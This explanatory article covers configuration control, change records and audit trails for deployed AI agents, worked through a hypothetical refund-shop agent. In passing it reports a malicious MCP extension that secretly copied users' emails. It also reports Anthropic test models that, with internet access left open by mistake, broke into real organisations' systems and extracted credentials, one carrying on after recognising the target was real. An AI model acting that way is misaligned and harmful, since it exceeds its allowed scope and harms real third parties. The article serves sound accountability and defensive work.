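# Change records for deployed AI agents: configuration control, audit trails and accountability

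## What can change in a deployed agent, and why records are at issue

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that act on other systems, for example to look up an order, send an email or pay out money. A change record for an agent states what changed, when, who changed it and why, what evidence supported the change and who authorised it. Rules require medical device makers and financial firms to record and test changes to their software and to have someone approve them. How far these obligations should extend to agents is an open question. Editing a sentence can be enough to change what an agent does. In May 2025, for example, xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit for its chatbot Grok's unsolicited remarks on South African politics.

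Usually one company, the provider, supplies the model or the whole agent, and another, the deployer, uses the agent for its own purposes. Tests before release cannot establish how the agent will behave afterwards. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that deployers and users connect an agent to tools and services after release, and that two agents built on the same underlying system can behave differently because their prompts and tools differ.

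### One cycle of an agent

A hypothetical shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. It also has an extension, which is an add-on that gives an agent new tools or instructions. This one comes from a third party and sorts complaints by type. The shop calls the model through a model alias, a name that the provider can switch to a different version of the model without the shop doing anything.

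A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The ordinary code surrounding the model then assembles a package of text. According to the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the model receives the system prompt, the complete conversation and the configuration of the available tools. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model gets in every session, before anything the user says. The shop's system prompt includes a line on what proof of return a customer must show.

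The model replies with text, which can include a request to use a tool. The request gives the tool's name and the details it needs, such as an order number. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding code reads the request, looks up the order and sends the result back to the model with the rest of the conversation. The model may then request a refund, which the code pays, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

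The model receives a tool's description and results, but not its code. Someone can therefore rewrite the order-lookup tool's code, and the text that reaches the model will stay the same until the tool's results change. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers, outside the deployer's systems.

### What can change, and who can change it

Almost everything in this loop stays open to alteration after the agent goes live.

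| Part | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An employee rewords a rule on refunds | Deployer; provider, if it supplies the finished agent |
| Tools | A developer rewrites the code that looks up orders | Deployer; provider, for tools on its own servers; sometimes the agent itself |
| Permissions | A manager raises the largest refund the agent may pay | Deployer; user, for accounts the user connects |
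| Extensions | An add-on installs its newest version | Third-party maker; deployer, by installing or removing it |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about a customer | The agent itself; user, through what they tell it; deployer |
| Model version | A newer model starts answering under the same name | Provider; deployer, by choosing another model |
| Settings | The default amount of reasoning before an answer drops | Provider, for defaults; deployer |
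| Surrounding code | An update cuts how much of the conversation the model receives | Deployer; provider, if it supplies the finished agent |

Prompts change often. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of the standing-instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, found that between 59% and 67% of files had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of edits with a short explanatory message). These messages often say little about the prompt change. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes through 243 open-source projects up to August 2024. Of 931 commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and 142 of those described it only in general terms, such as "Tweak prompts". Only 62, about one in fifteen of all the messages, gave any detail on what the developer had changed or hoped to achieve.

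These are early figures from Python projects, and a business with a compliance department may do better or worse. The projects all used Git, a version-control program that automatically stores the old text, the new text, the date and the author, so their records mainly lacked the reason for each change. When someone edits a prompt in a web form, even the old wording may be lost.

An extension's maker decides when it changes. Many extensions now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, and through the protocol's public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of that registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 tool servers that had published more than one. About half (51.1%) had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently,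 for instance by rewording a description while keeping every identifier the same. The census also found that 370 had moved to a different host under an unchanged name. The registry does not hold definitions of the individual tools, so it would not show a change in what a tool does. Such changes are common. In the sample behind *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified 32.5% of servers' initial tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%.

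Kraishan's percentages cover only servers that had already published an update, so they overstate the risk for someone with an average extension. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, three-quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

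But Bharti measured the registry's text, not the tools' behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers for 77 days. Seven tools drifted from their original responses while every server's recorded version stayed the same, so a deployer who logged only version numbers would have missed all seven changes.

When an agent calls its model through an alias, the provider decides when the model changes. Google tells customers that its "latest" aliases switch with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and recommends a specific stable model for most production applications. In 2026 Google moved the alias for its Flash models on 21 January and again on 19 May. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four new snapshots behind the alias "chat-latest" between 5 May and 6 August.

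A request that names a specific model version may still go to a different one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes a firmer promise, that each model ID names one fixed snapshot and that an updated version ships under a new ID. But the company warns that it can still change the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour.

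Fixed versions also expire. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers normally get at least six months' notice before OpenAI retires a generally available model. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to be retired on 11 December 2026. A deployer that pins a version therefore has some control over when to change but cannot delay indefinitely.

A company's own procedures can easily miss a switch of model. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents inside institutions, explains that traditional change control would not catch the switch because the provider's release is not a change event at the institution that uses the model. Detecting the switch can take little work, though. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, includes the name of the specific model that answered in each response, and a deployer who called an alias can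 log that name.

An agent's behavior can change without anyone editing a prompt or a setting. Many agents store notes from past sessions and read them in later ones, and *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how such notes can influence unrelated tool calls. In one test case, the stored memories describe a user called Marcus as taking the direct route and regarding review of his work as a waste of time. The error being tested for is applying these preferences to a software release, by choosing a direct rollout and approving it in the preceding checks without proper scrutiny.

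### Change control and its three duties

Change control is the procedure by which people propose, assess, test, approve, install and record a change. It long predates AI. Software engineers count it as one of four activities in configuration management, which *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) lists as identifying the parts, controlling changes to them, tracking their status, and verifying and auditing the result. Vendors already sell tools that do some of this for agents. The paper compares five platforms for running AI applications. All five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in fixed baseline, meaning a record of which version of each part of the agent was in force at a given time. Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, is proposing a model to fill this gap.

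Change control combines three distinct duties: a company must record a change, test it before use, and have someone other than its author authorise it.

A company can meet one of these requirements and neglect the others. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cautions that a version record does not establish that anyone validated each change, even when combined with a system for responding to alerts. One of the systems it covers, Cerebrum, distributes agents with their version history but does not formally vet the agents that people upload. A manager can also approve a change that nobody has tested, and a developer can test a change thoroughly without keeping any record of the tests.

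The duties also differ in how much time and effort they take. Recording takes the least, and it mostly helps whoever later has to work out what happened. Testing takes longer but can stop a bad change before it reaches a customer. Tafreshipour and colleagues offer a little evidence that prompt changes need testing. In the seven projects where they could compare outputs before and after a prompt change, the change had the effect the developer intended in four, no effect in two and an unintended effect in one. The sample is very small, but it gives no reason to trust an untested edit. Approval takes a second person's time and can delay an urgent fix, but it attaches a name to the decision.

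All three can apply even when the agent makes the change itself. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a working system in which a model makes the tools. The system logs the tool version, inputs and outputs at every call, and a corrected tool goes into service only after it passes held-out tests and a manual review.

Which duties a deployer can perform depends on who controls the part being changed. The refund shop can record, test and approve changes to its own prompt. When the model behind the alias is switched, the shop can record the switch, and can test the new version if notice arrives in time, but it can't veto the change. Its only real chance to withhold approval was when it decided to use an alias.

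### The refund agent in March

On 3 March an employee of the shop loosens the line about proof of return in the system prompt. On 5 March the complaint-sorting extension updates automatically. On 9 March the provider changes the model behind the alias. By 12 March wrong refunds have risen from 1% to 2% of cases.

The employee's edit is the most obvious possible cause because it concerned refunds, but the updated extension may be filing complaints under a type for which the agent asks for less proof. Or the new model may interpret the loosened line more leniently than the old one did, in which case neither change would have done harm alone. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a similar case in which a prompt update drops the instruction to escalate unresolved problems, a model upgrade changes how the agent interprets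 "escalate", and support tickets go missing unnoticed until users complain.

The refund figures alone will not show which change caused the rise in wrong refunds. Suppose the shop handles 100 cases a day. Over 3 and 4 March, when only the prompt had changed, it would expect two wrong refunds at the old rate and four at the doubled rate. Even at the old rate, four or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. By 5 March the extension had changed too. With three changes, each present or absent, there are eight possible versions of the agent, and the shop ran only four: the original, one with the new prompt line, one with the new line and extension, and one with all three changes. To test the other four, someone would have to rerun past cases, and would need the old prompt wording, the old extension and the old model.

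Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three changes. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March, it introduced a bug in the surrounding code that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added a line to the prompt limiting the length of replies, which made the agent's coding worse in combination with other prompt changes.

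Each change affected different users at different times, and at first Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Human and automated code review and several kinds of test had missed the fault, and confirming its cause took over a week. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the prompt line. Engineers found a 3% drop in one evaluation only when they removed lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests. The company has since promised to run broad tests on every system prompt change to Claude Code and has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit.

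Anthropic had made all three of the changes it was investigating, but the shop made only one of its three. The other two happened at companies whose records the shop may never see. What records would the shop need to have kept, by 12 March, to find out why the wrong refunds doubled? And who should answer for those refunds: the employee who changed the line, the manager who let employees change lines, the maker of the extension, or the provider that switched the model?

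## Which parts of an agent belong to its configuration

The shop needs a list of the parts to track before it can properly record changes to its agent. Makers of cars, drugs and computer systems already draw up such lists, and the terms "configuration item" and "baseline" come from their standards.

### Items and baselines

NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) defines a configuration item as an identifiable part of a system that people single out for configuration control. An item can be a machine, a program, a document or a group of these, as long as people label it, track it and treat it as one thing. The international standards body ISO (2017) instead defines an item by its purpose, as an entity within the configuration that satisfies an end-use function.

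Johnson and colleagues let each organisation decide how finely to divide its system. One may track all its laptops as a single item, while another tracks each laptop separately, which gives more control but takes more work. For an agent, one item for each prompt, tool, extension and model is about right. If the refund shop tracked its whole agent as one item, an entry reading "refund agent, version 7" would not show whether the prompt or a tool had changed. Tracking every line of the prompt separately would add work for little benefit, because anyone with two saved versions can compare them line by line.

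Johnson and colleagues define a baseline as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, and that they may change only through change control. ISO's definition also includes approval. Organisations keep older baselines so that they can review or return to them, and a new baseline implies that someone approved every change since the last one.

That implication easily fails for an agent. When the shop's complaint-sorting extension updated itself on 5 March, nobody at the shop approved anything, and from that day the running agent differed from the approved one. Someone investigating the wrong refunds needs to know what was running, so the more useful baseline for an agent is the recorded set of configuration items, with their versions, that was in force at a given time, approved or not. The shop still needs the approved set for comparison. Johnson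 and colleagues recommend comparing the two regularly, because controlling changes is usually not enough to keep a secure system secure.

### Where the boundary lies

Quessadda-Vial proposes that every artifact whose definition influences an agentic system's behaviour should be under configuration control. This is a good start, but it leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers material that passes through the agent while it works. A customer's complaint about a cracked kettle also influences behaviour, but nobody would put it under change control. A narrower rule is that a part belongs to the configuration if it can change after deployment and the change can alter the agent's behaviour across tasks. This rule includes the system prompt, which affects every case, and excludes the complaint, which affects only one.

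"Behaviour" has to include what the agent can do as well as what the model writes. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for listing an agent's parts and powers, uses the term "agentic authority drift" for a change in what an agent can or may do. This can happen while the model, the application code and the list of software packages all appear unchanged. Its examples include wider login credentials and looser approval requirements. If a manager at the shop raises the refund limit from £100 to £1,000, the model may write the same requests as before, but the code will now pay some that it used to reject.

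The rule is harder to apply to memory that the agent writes itself. A note that a customer dislikes long questions will shape every later conversation with her, so by the rule it is configuration. But an agent may save dozens of notes a day, and nobody will review each one before it takes effect. Quessadda-Vial separates the configuration, made up of fixed revisions, from observations made while the agent runs. It does not let those observations alter the configuration directly. Self-written memory fits neither category well, because it arises while the agent runs but then works much like an instruction.

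*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a partial answer by specifying an "Agent Bill of Materials", a list of everything that influences an agent at runtime. One optional entry is a hash of the agent's initial memory. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The entry therefore stops describing the agent's current memory once the agent saves its first note.

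A better solution is to control each item in the way that suits it. The shop can test and approve the rules for memory, such as what the agent may save, how long notes last and when the agent reads them. For the notes themselves, the shop only needs to record the time of each write and save a dated copy every night.

Instruction files that the agent can edit look similar but deserve stricter treatment. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. They found its persona, tool definitions and curated memory in editable text files in the same folder. OpenClaw can work with local files, so it may be able to rewrite its own persona file unless its owner restricts it. Their inventory lists backups of the main settings file but no backups of the persona files.

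The rule applies no matter who makes the edit. If an agent rewords a refund instruction, the new wording should pass the same test and approval as an employee's edit before it takes effect. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the file read-only for the agent and let it propose edits elsewhere.

A retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the surrounding code picks passages to show the model, raises a different problem. Suppose the shop rebuilds one every night from its returns policy and product pages. A new returns policy changes how many cases are handled, much as a new line in the prompt would. But a new price does too, so the rule, taken literally, would make most of the shop's data configuration. If prices count, it's hard to see why the order database, the stock list and the courier's timetable don't.

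An agent's configuration can sensibly include documents that contain instructions for how the agent should act and exclude those that only contain facts for it to look up. A shop's returns policy should then go through change control, but its prices can change freely as long as the shop keeps a dated copy of each night's search index. The log of a case may contain the passages that the model received, but without the old index nobody can find out what else the search could have returned. Some documents contain both facts and instructions, such as a product page that reads "clearance item, no refunds".

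The shop doesn't control every part of its agent. When a tool runs on someone else's server, the server's owner can rewrite the tool description the model receives. NIST defines a configuration item as a target of control, and the shop can't control that server. It can control its connection to the server, so the item should be the description the shop last received, together with the decision to stay connected.

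A model alias can also hide a change. The shop's settings contained the same alias before and after 9 March, although the model behind it had changed. Quessadda-Vial's baselines avoid this problem by pointing to exact revisions, never to an item whose content can change. For the shop, that means recording the name of the model that actually answered.

An organization that lists a part as belonging to an agent's configuration commits to recording that part. Whether it can also test and approve changes depends on how often the part changes and whether anyone can hold a change back.

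### CrowdStrike and the trouble with "mere data"

A company might accept this list but still believe that most of the items on it are data and so need less care than code. The security company CrowdStrike made a similar distinction in its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program go through extensive internal tests and then Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, the company sends out small content files that tell the sensor which patterns to look for. A CrowdStrike glossary (2024) compares these files to instruction manuals for sensors. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says this rapidly delivered content is "configuration data; it is not code".

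In February 2024 a new version of CrowdStrike's sensor introduced a type of content with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no problems at first because the tests and the earliest content files had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file that required a comparison with the 21st value. An automated validator passed the file on the false assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Sensors that received the file tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices were affected.

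CrowdStrike was right that the file wasn't code, but it triggered a fault that had been in the code for about five months. Microsoft's certification could not have caught the combination, because its tests used the content files that were current at the time. The new file needed to be tested inside the actual sensor. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of matching rules this way, releases it to successively larger groups of machines, and lets customers choose when and where to accept updates.

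The company kept its two release processes separate. The fast one lets the company respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code, and fully certifying every file would defeat that purpose. This is a fair argument against putting each prompt edit through a complete software release, but it doesn't justify skipping tests.

Calling something "data" is even less reassuring with an agent, because the prompt, tool descriptions and saved notes all reach the model as text that can change what it does. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* includes treating system prompts and guardrail settings as low-risk in its list of common mistakes. A wrong refund is also harder to notice than a Windows crash, because it looks much like a correct one.

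### When the prompt and the network disagree

A baseline that lists the prompt, tools and model correctly can still mislead if it omits the machines and networks around them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines, in an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, had live internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about it until Anthropic searched its transcripts in July.

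Three models being tested without their usual safeguards broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, the test's fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. These tests were not customer deployments and are weak evidence of how often deployed agents meet this problem, but they show clearly how it can arise.

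Version records for the prompt and the model would not have exposed the fault, because both were the versions Anthropic meant to use. The prompt contained a statement about the network that nobody had properly checked against the network. An agent's baseline should therefore include the networks, accounts and systems it can reach.

NIST's general requirement for baselines, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-2* reproduces, already covers connectivity and network topology. But someone also has to compare the written baseline with what is running. Anthropic acknowledges that careful validation of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Even trying to load an outside web page from one of the machines might have revealed it.

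In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a follow-up from 31 August 2026, Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also advises them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment. The refund shop could follow the same advice. If its prompt states that the agent cannot pay more than £100, that statement becomes false when a manager raises the limit in the payment system. An instruction not to pay more than £100 may be out of date after the change, but it still restrains the agent.

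Anthropic also blames the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which an accurate baseline would not have corrected. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real.

### An extension that turned malicious

The open network was an accident, but outsiders can also change part of an agent on purpose. In 2025 someone unaffiliated with the email service Postmark published an extension, postmark-mcp, that let agents send email through Postmark. It was published on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Koi, the security company that reported the problem, the author copied Postmark's legitimate code, and the extension worked as advertised for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the author's server.

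ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 of the postmark-mcp package to 17 September 2025. Nine days later, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious from that version onwards.

Nobody has established how many companies lost emails. Koi, which sells protection against this sort of attack, guessed about 300 by assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,600, which also doesn't show how many organisations used the package.

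The model had no way to detect the theft, since it called the tool to send an email and the email went out. After the author deleted the package from npm, installed copies kept working. A company with a record of its extension versions could have looked up whether it was running 1.0.16 instead of having to search its machines.

### Pinning, hashing and re-approval

A deployer can pin an extension to one version, so that a newer one installs only when someone chooses to install it. It can also hash each tool's description at approval and compare the hash whenever the agent connects, or hold every change it detects until a person gives fresh approval. Each method covers only some changes.

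| Change | Pin the version | Hash the description | Re-approve on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of an extension on the deployer's own machines | Blocks it | Detects it only if the description changes | Works if updates wait for approval |
| New wording of a tool description on the maker's server | Often no help | Detects it | Works if a changed hash stops the tool |
| New code on the maker's server, same description | Often no help | Misses it | Nothing triggers a review |
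| New model behind an alias | Blocks it if the deployer pins a specific model instead, until that version retires | Misses it | Comes too late, unless notice arrives first |

Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept out the malicious line, but it would not have protected anyone who first installed the package at 1.0.16. Pinning also blocks fixes, so someone has to keep reading release notes and deciding when to upgrade. For a tool on a remote server, a fixed version number may mean very little, as *ProbeID* showed.

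Hashing a tool's description helps against a maker who rewords it to steer the model. It would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, if Koi is right that only the one line of code changed. A hash of the whole package would have shown that something had changed, but not that the change was harmful. Deployers also can't hash code that is on someone else's server.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) hashes the agent's definition to detect whether anyone inside the company has swapped the model, added a tool or weakened the prompt after approval. But if the definition identifies the model only by an alias, the hash does not change when the provider switches models.

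Re-approval depends on a separate mechanism to detect the change and on a reviewer who reads it carefully. After fifteen harmless versions of postmark-mcp, a reviewer would have had little reason to study the next one, and the bad code was on line 231. Reviewers will read more carefully if they have less to read. Bharti found that a few registry entries account for most of the changes, so a deployer could cut the work considerably by avoiding the extensions that change most often.

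If the code of a tool on a remote server changes but its description doesn't, the change can get past all of these defences. Replaying a fixed set of calls, as in the *ProbeID* experiment, will catch the change if it alters the tool's responses. That test would probably have missed the hidden copies, because the tool still sent the email and reported success. To detect or block such copies, a deployer needs evidence from outside the tool, such as the email service's log of recipients, or a restriction on which addresses the tool can send to.

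### The refund agent's manifest

The shop can now write out its agent's baseline as a manifest, a list of items and their versions. The one below shows the versions on 2 March, the day before the first change, and on 12 March, by which time wrong refunds had doubled. The version numbers and shortened hashes are made up.

| Item | 2 March | 12 March | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Version 14, hash 7c1e | Version 15, hash b09a | Shop's own files |
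| Model | Alias "latest"; model A answered | Alias "latest"; model B answered | Model name in each response |
| Settings | Medium reasoning | Medium reasoning | Request sent to the provider |
| Order-lookup tool | Version 3.2 | Version 3.2 | Shop's own files |
| Refund tool | Version 1.8 | Version 1.8 | Shop's own files |
| Complaint-sorting extension | Version 2.3; package 41fd; description e6c2 | Version 2.4; package 9a70; description e6c2 | Installed package |
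| Permissions | Read orders; refund up to £100 | Read orders; refund up to £100 | Nightly test in the payment system |
| Returns policy in the index | Hash 55d3 | Hash 55d3 | Check after each nightly rebuild |
| Memory | Rules version 2; 212 notes | Rules version 2; 231 notes | Nightly copy |
| Surrounding code | Build 88 | Build 88 | Shop's own files |
| Network access | Orders, payments and model provider only | Orders, payments and model provider only | Nightly connection test |

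The prompt, the model and the extension differ between the two dates. The extension's package changed, but its description has the same hash in both columns, so a check of the description alone would have missed the change on 5 March. The agent has also saved 19 new notes. If the agent reads only the notes about the customer it is serving, the shop can quickly check whether the extra wrong refunds went to the customers in the new notes.

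The unchanged rows are also useful because they let the shop set aside parts such as the refund tool and the returns policy and spend its time on the parts that did change. This works only to the extent that the entries are true, so the permissions and network rows come from tests rather than a settings page. The model row is the least reliable because the shop has to trust the provider about which model answered. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes that providers of closed models issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of the service.

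Most of this can be automated. AWS recommends taking scheduled snapshots of each environment's configuration, comparing them, and raising an alert for any difference that doesn't match an approved change. If the shop had taken snapshots nightly in March, an alert would have flagged the extension within a day. A date alone may still not identify which configuration handled a case. If the extension updated at noon, for example, the refunds of 5 March came from two different agents. The shop can solve this by giving the manifest a new number at every change and storing that number with every case the agent handles.

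The manifest doesn't show who reworded the prompt or why; that information belongs in a change record. The manifest also isn't enough to restore the old agent. A hash can confirm that a saved prompt is the right one, but nobody can recover the prompt from the hash, so the shop has to keep the items themselves as well. It can't keep a copy of the provider's model, so it can rerun old cases only while the provider still offers model A.

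## What a change record should contain

The refund shop needs a change record for each difference between the two columns of its manifest. Many companies will think they already have these records, because their software saves old versions, logs releases and stores the agent's conversations.

### Versions, deployments and activity

Suppose the old prompt told the agent to pay a refund once courier tracking showed the item had reached the warehouse. The new prompt also lets the agent accept a drop-off receipt. The employee saved the new prompt as version 15 at 10:20 on 3 March, and it went live at 14:05.

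The shop's version history contains both wordings, the time of the edit and the login of the person who saved it. The shop also needs its deployment log, which lists when each version went live, including any return to an older one. With that log, it can tell which prompt handled a refund at 11:30, when version 15 existed but the agent was still running on version 14. Only the activity log, which records the agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls during operation, shows what the agent did with a particular customer. For example, it could show that a customer sent a photo of a receipt at 16:10 and the agent paid her £38.

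With all three logs, an investigator can work out that the agent paid on a receipt while the new line was in force, but not whether the shop wanted it to. The courier's tracking may have been running days late, and the employee may have meant to restore the old line once it recovered. Or the shop may have decided to trust its customers permanently and accept a few more wrong refunds. The prompt, the release time and the conversation would be the same in both cases.

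If a change record omits the reasons for an instruction, the people who maintain the prompt may struggle to distinguish a lasting requirement from a workaround for an earlier model or fault. They may then keep instructions that no longer serve any purpose, or delete ones that do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026), a study of how five coding agents' instructions changed over time, raises this problem.

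### Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose putting technical changes and human decisions into one time-ordered sequence. Software writes the technical events automatically, for example when a training run ends, a deployment completes or someone changes the prompt template of a live system. People write the governance events, which come in three types:

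- An approval authorises a step, such as putting a new version into use.
- A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, for a limited time or scope.
- An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, such as that the testing was complete.

Each governance event names the person who decided and gives the reason, what the decision covers, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

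Recording events in one sequence makes their order easy to check. If version 15 went live at 14:05 and the manager's approval is timestamped 15:00, she approved something that was already running. That would be easy to miss if the approval were in an email and the release in a separate system. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that stricter systems for high-risk uses could require an approval before any deployment completes.

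Every event has the same core fields: an event number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a free-form field for details. Two hashes link each entry to the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. Entries can also include a signature.

None of these fields identifies an agent's prompt, tools or extensions, so a deployer would have to put these in the details or add fields, which the design allows. The simplest addition is the manifest number, which covers all of an agent's parts. The core fields also omit the reason for a change. Governance events have a place for it, but if nobody approves an edit there may be no such event, and the trail will show a new prompt with no explanation. A change record should therefore require a reason even when nobody approves the change.

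The Python library llm-audit-trail is a small working version. It can record training runs, register datasets and log requests to a live model, by default without keeping the full text. Managers or compliance officers use a separate command-line tool to record the details of approvals, waivers and attestations in the same file. Another function checks the chain of hashes and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

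The library shows that a developer can add this kind of recording to common software with little new code, and that people who don't program can contribute to the same record. Nobody has tested it in a real investigation. Ojewale and colleagues describe two imagined cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts clinical notes, and sketch how investigators would search the trail. They acknowledge that the trail would establish the order of events but not which events caused others. Software can require staff to enter reasons but can't ensure that the reasons are useful, and the sketches can't show whether busy staff would fill them in properly.

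### The record for 3 March

Here is a full record of the employee's edit. The details are invented, but the versions and hashes match the manifest.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 147, opened 3 March, 10:05 |
| Item | Refund agent's system prompt |
| Versions | 14 (hash 7c1e) to 15 (hash b09a) |
| Manifest | Number 61 to number 62 |
| Old line | "Pay a refund once courier tracking shows that the item has reached our warehouse." |
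| New line | "Pay a refund once courier tracking shows that the item has reached our warehouse, or the customer shows a drop-off receipt." |
| Author | Dana Reeve, customer support, from her own login; no AI help with the wording |
| Reason | Courier tracking has run four days late since 24 February; 31 customers have complained about slow refunds |
| Expected effect | Refunds arrive about four days sooner; wrong refunds stay near 1% |
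| Evidence | Tried by hand on five February cases, all correct; no wider test |
| Authority | Support manager's standing permission of 12 January to reword prompt lines; nobody reviewed this edit |
| Scope and end | All refund cases; restore the old line when tracking recovers; review by 17 March |
| Timing | Saved 3 March, 10:20; live 3 March, 14:05 |
| Way back | Version 14, in use without known problems since 19 January |
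| Links | Complaint tickets, deployment log entry, saved copies of both prompts |

Software can fill in the versions, hashes, times and login. The rest has to come from Reeve, and she should write it before the change goes live. If she wrote the reason on 12 March, after the wrong refunds had been discovered, she might describe the edit as more careful than it was. Recording the expected effect in advance is particularly useful because someone can later compare it with what happened. Reeve expected wrong refunds to stay near 1%, but they reached 2%.

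The record also helps the investigator decide where to look. Her edit could have caused refunds on a receipt for parcels that never arrived or contained the wrong item. If most of the extra wrong refunds are of this kind, the new line is a likely cause. If they went to customers who showed neither tracking nor a receipt, the investigator should examine the extension or the model. If the courier's tracking recovered on 6 March, somebody should have restored the old line before most of the wrong refunds happened.

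The entries for evidence and authority are useful partly because they're unflattering. Five correct cases prove very little, because an agent that got 2% of refunds wrong would pass such a test about nine times in ten. "Nobody reviewed this edit" is much better than a blank, which could mean that no review took place or that someone forgot to record it. Reeve has fully met the duty to record her change, and her record shows that the shop barely met the other two duties.

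This is more than vendors usually ask for. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends that each version carry a number, a description of the change, an author and a reference to its test results, but not the reason for the change or the name of its approver. AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* ranks companies' practices on five levels, and approval gates and logs of who made each change appear only at the third. AWS also sensibly advises teams to choose in advance a known good version to roll back to, because the previous version may have been live for only an hour.

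### The changes of 5 and 9 March

The shop should also open records for the two changes it didn't make, although it can't complete them.

| Field | Extension, 5 March | Model, 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Version 2.3 to 2.4; the shop can compare the packages if it kept the old one | Model A to model B; the shop can't inspect either |
| When | Time of installation | Between A's last answer and B's first |
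| Who | The maker's publishing account | The provider; probably no named person |
| Why | The maker's release notes, if any | The provider's announcement, if any |
| Evidence before use | The maker's tests, if published | The provider's tests, if published; the shop's own, if notice came in time |
| Authority at the shop | Whoever left automatic updates on | Whoever chose the alias |

Such records should also include when the shop noticed the change. If a change happened on 9 March and the shop noticed it on 12 March, the shop could not have reacted during those three days. The shop should also attribute any reason for the change to the company that gave it. For example, "Improves sorting accuracy" in the release notes is the maker's description of its own work, which nobody at the shop has checked.

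The authority row is the one the shop can always investigate. Someone at the shop switched on automatic updates or left them on, and someone typed the alias into the settings. Those were decisions about future changes, so each should have its own change record, with a name and a reason. If nobody remembers who made the decision, the name should be recorded as "unknown".

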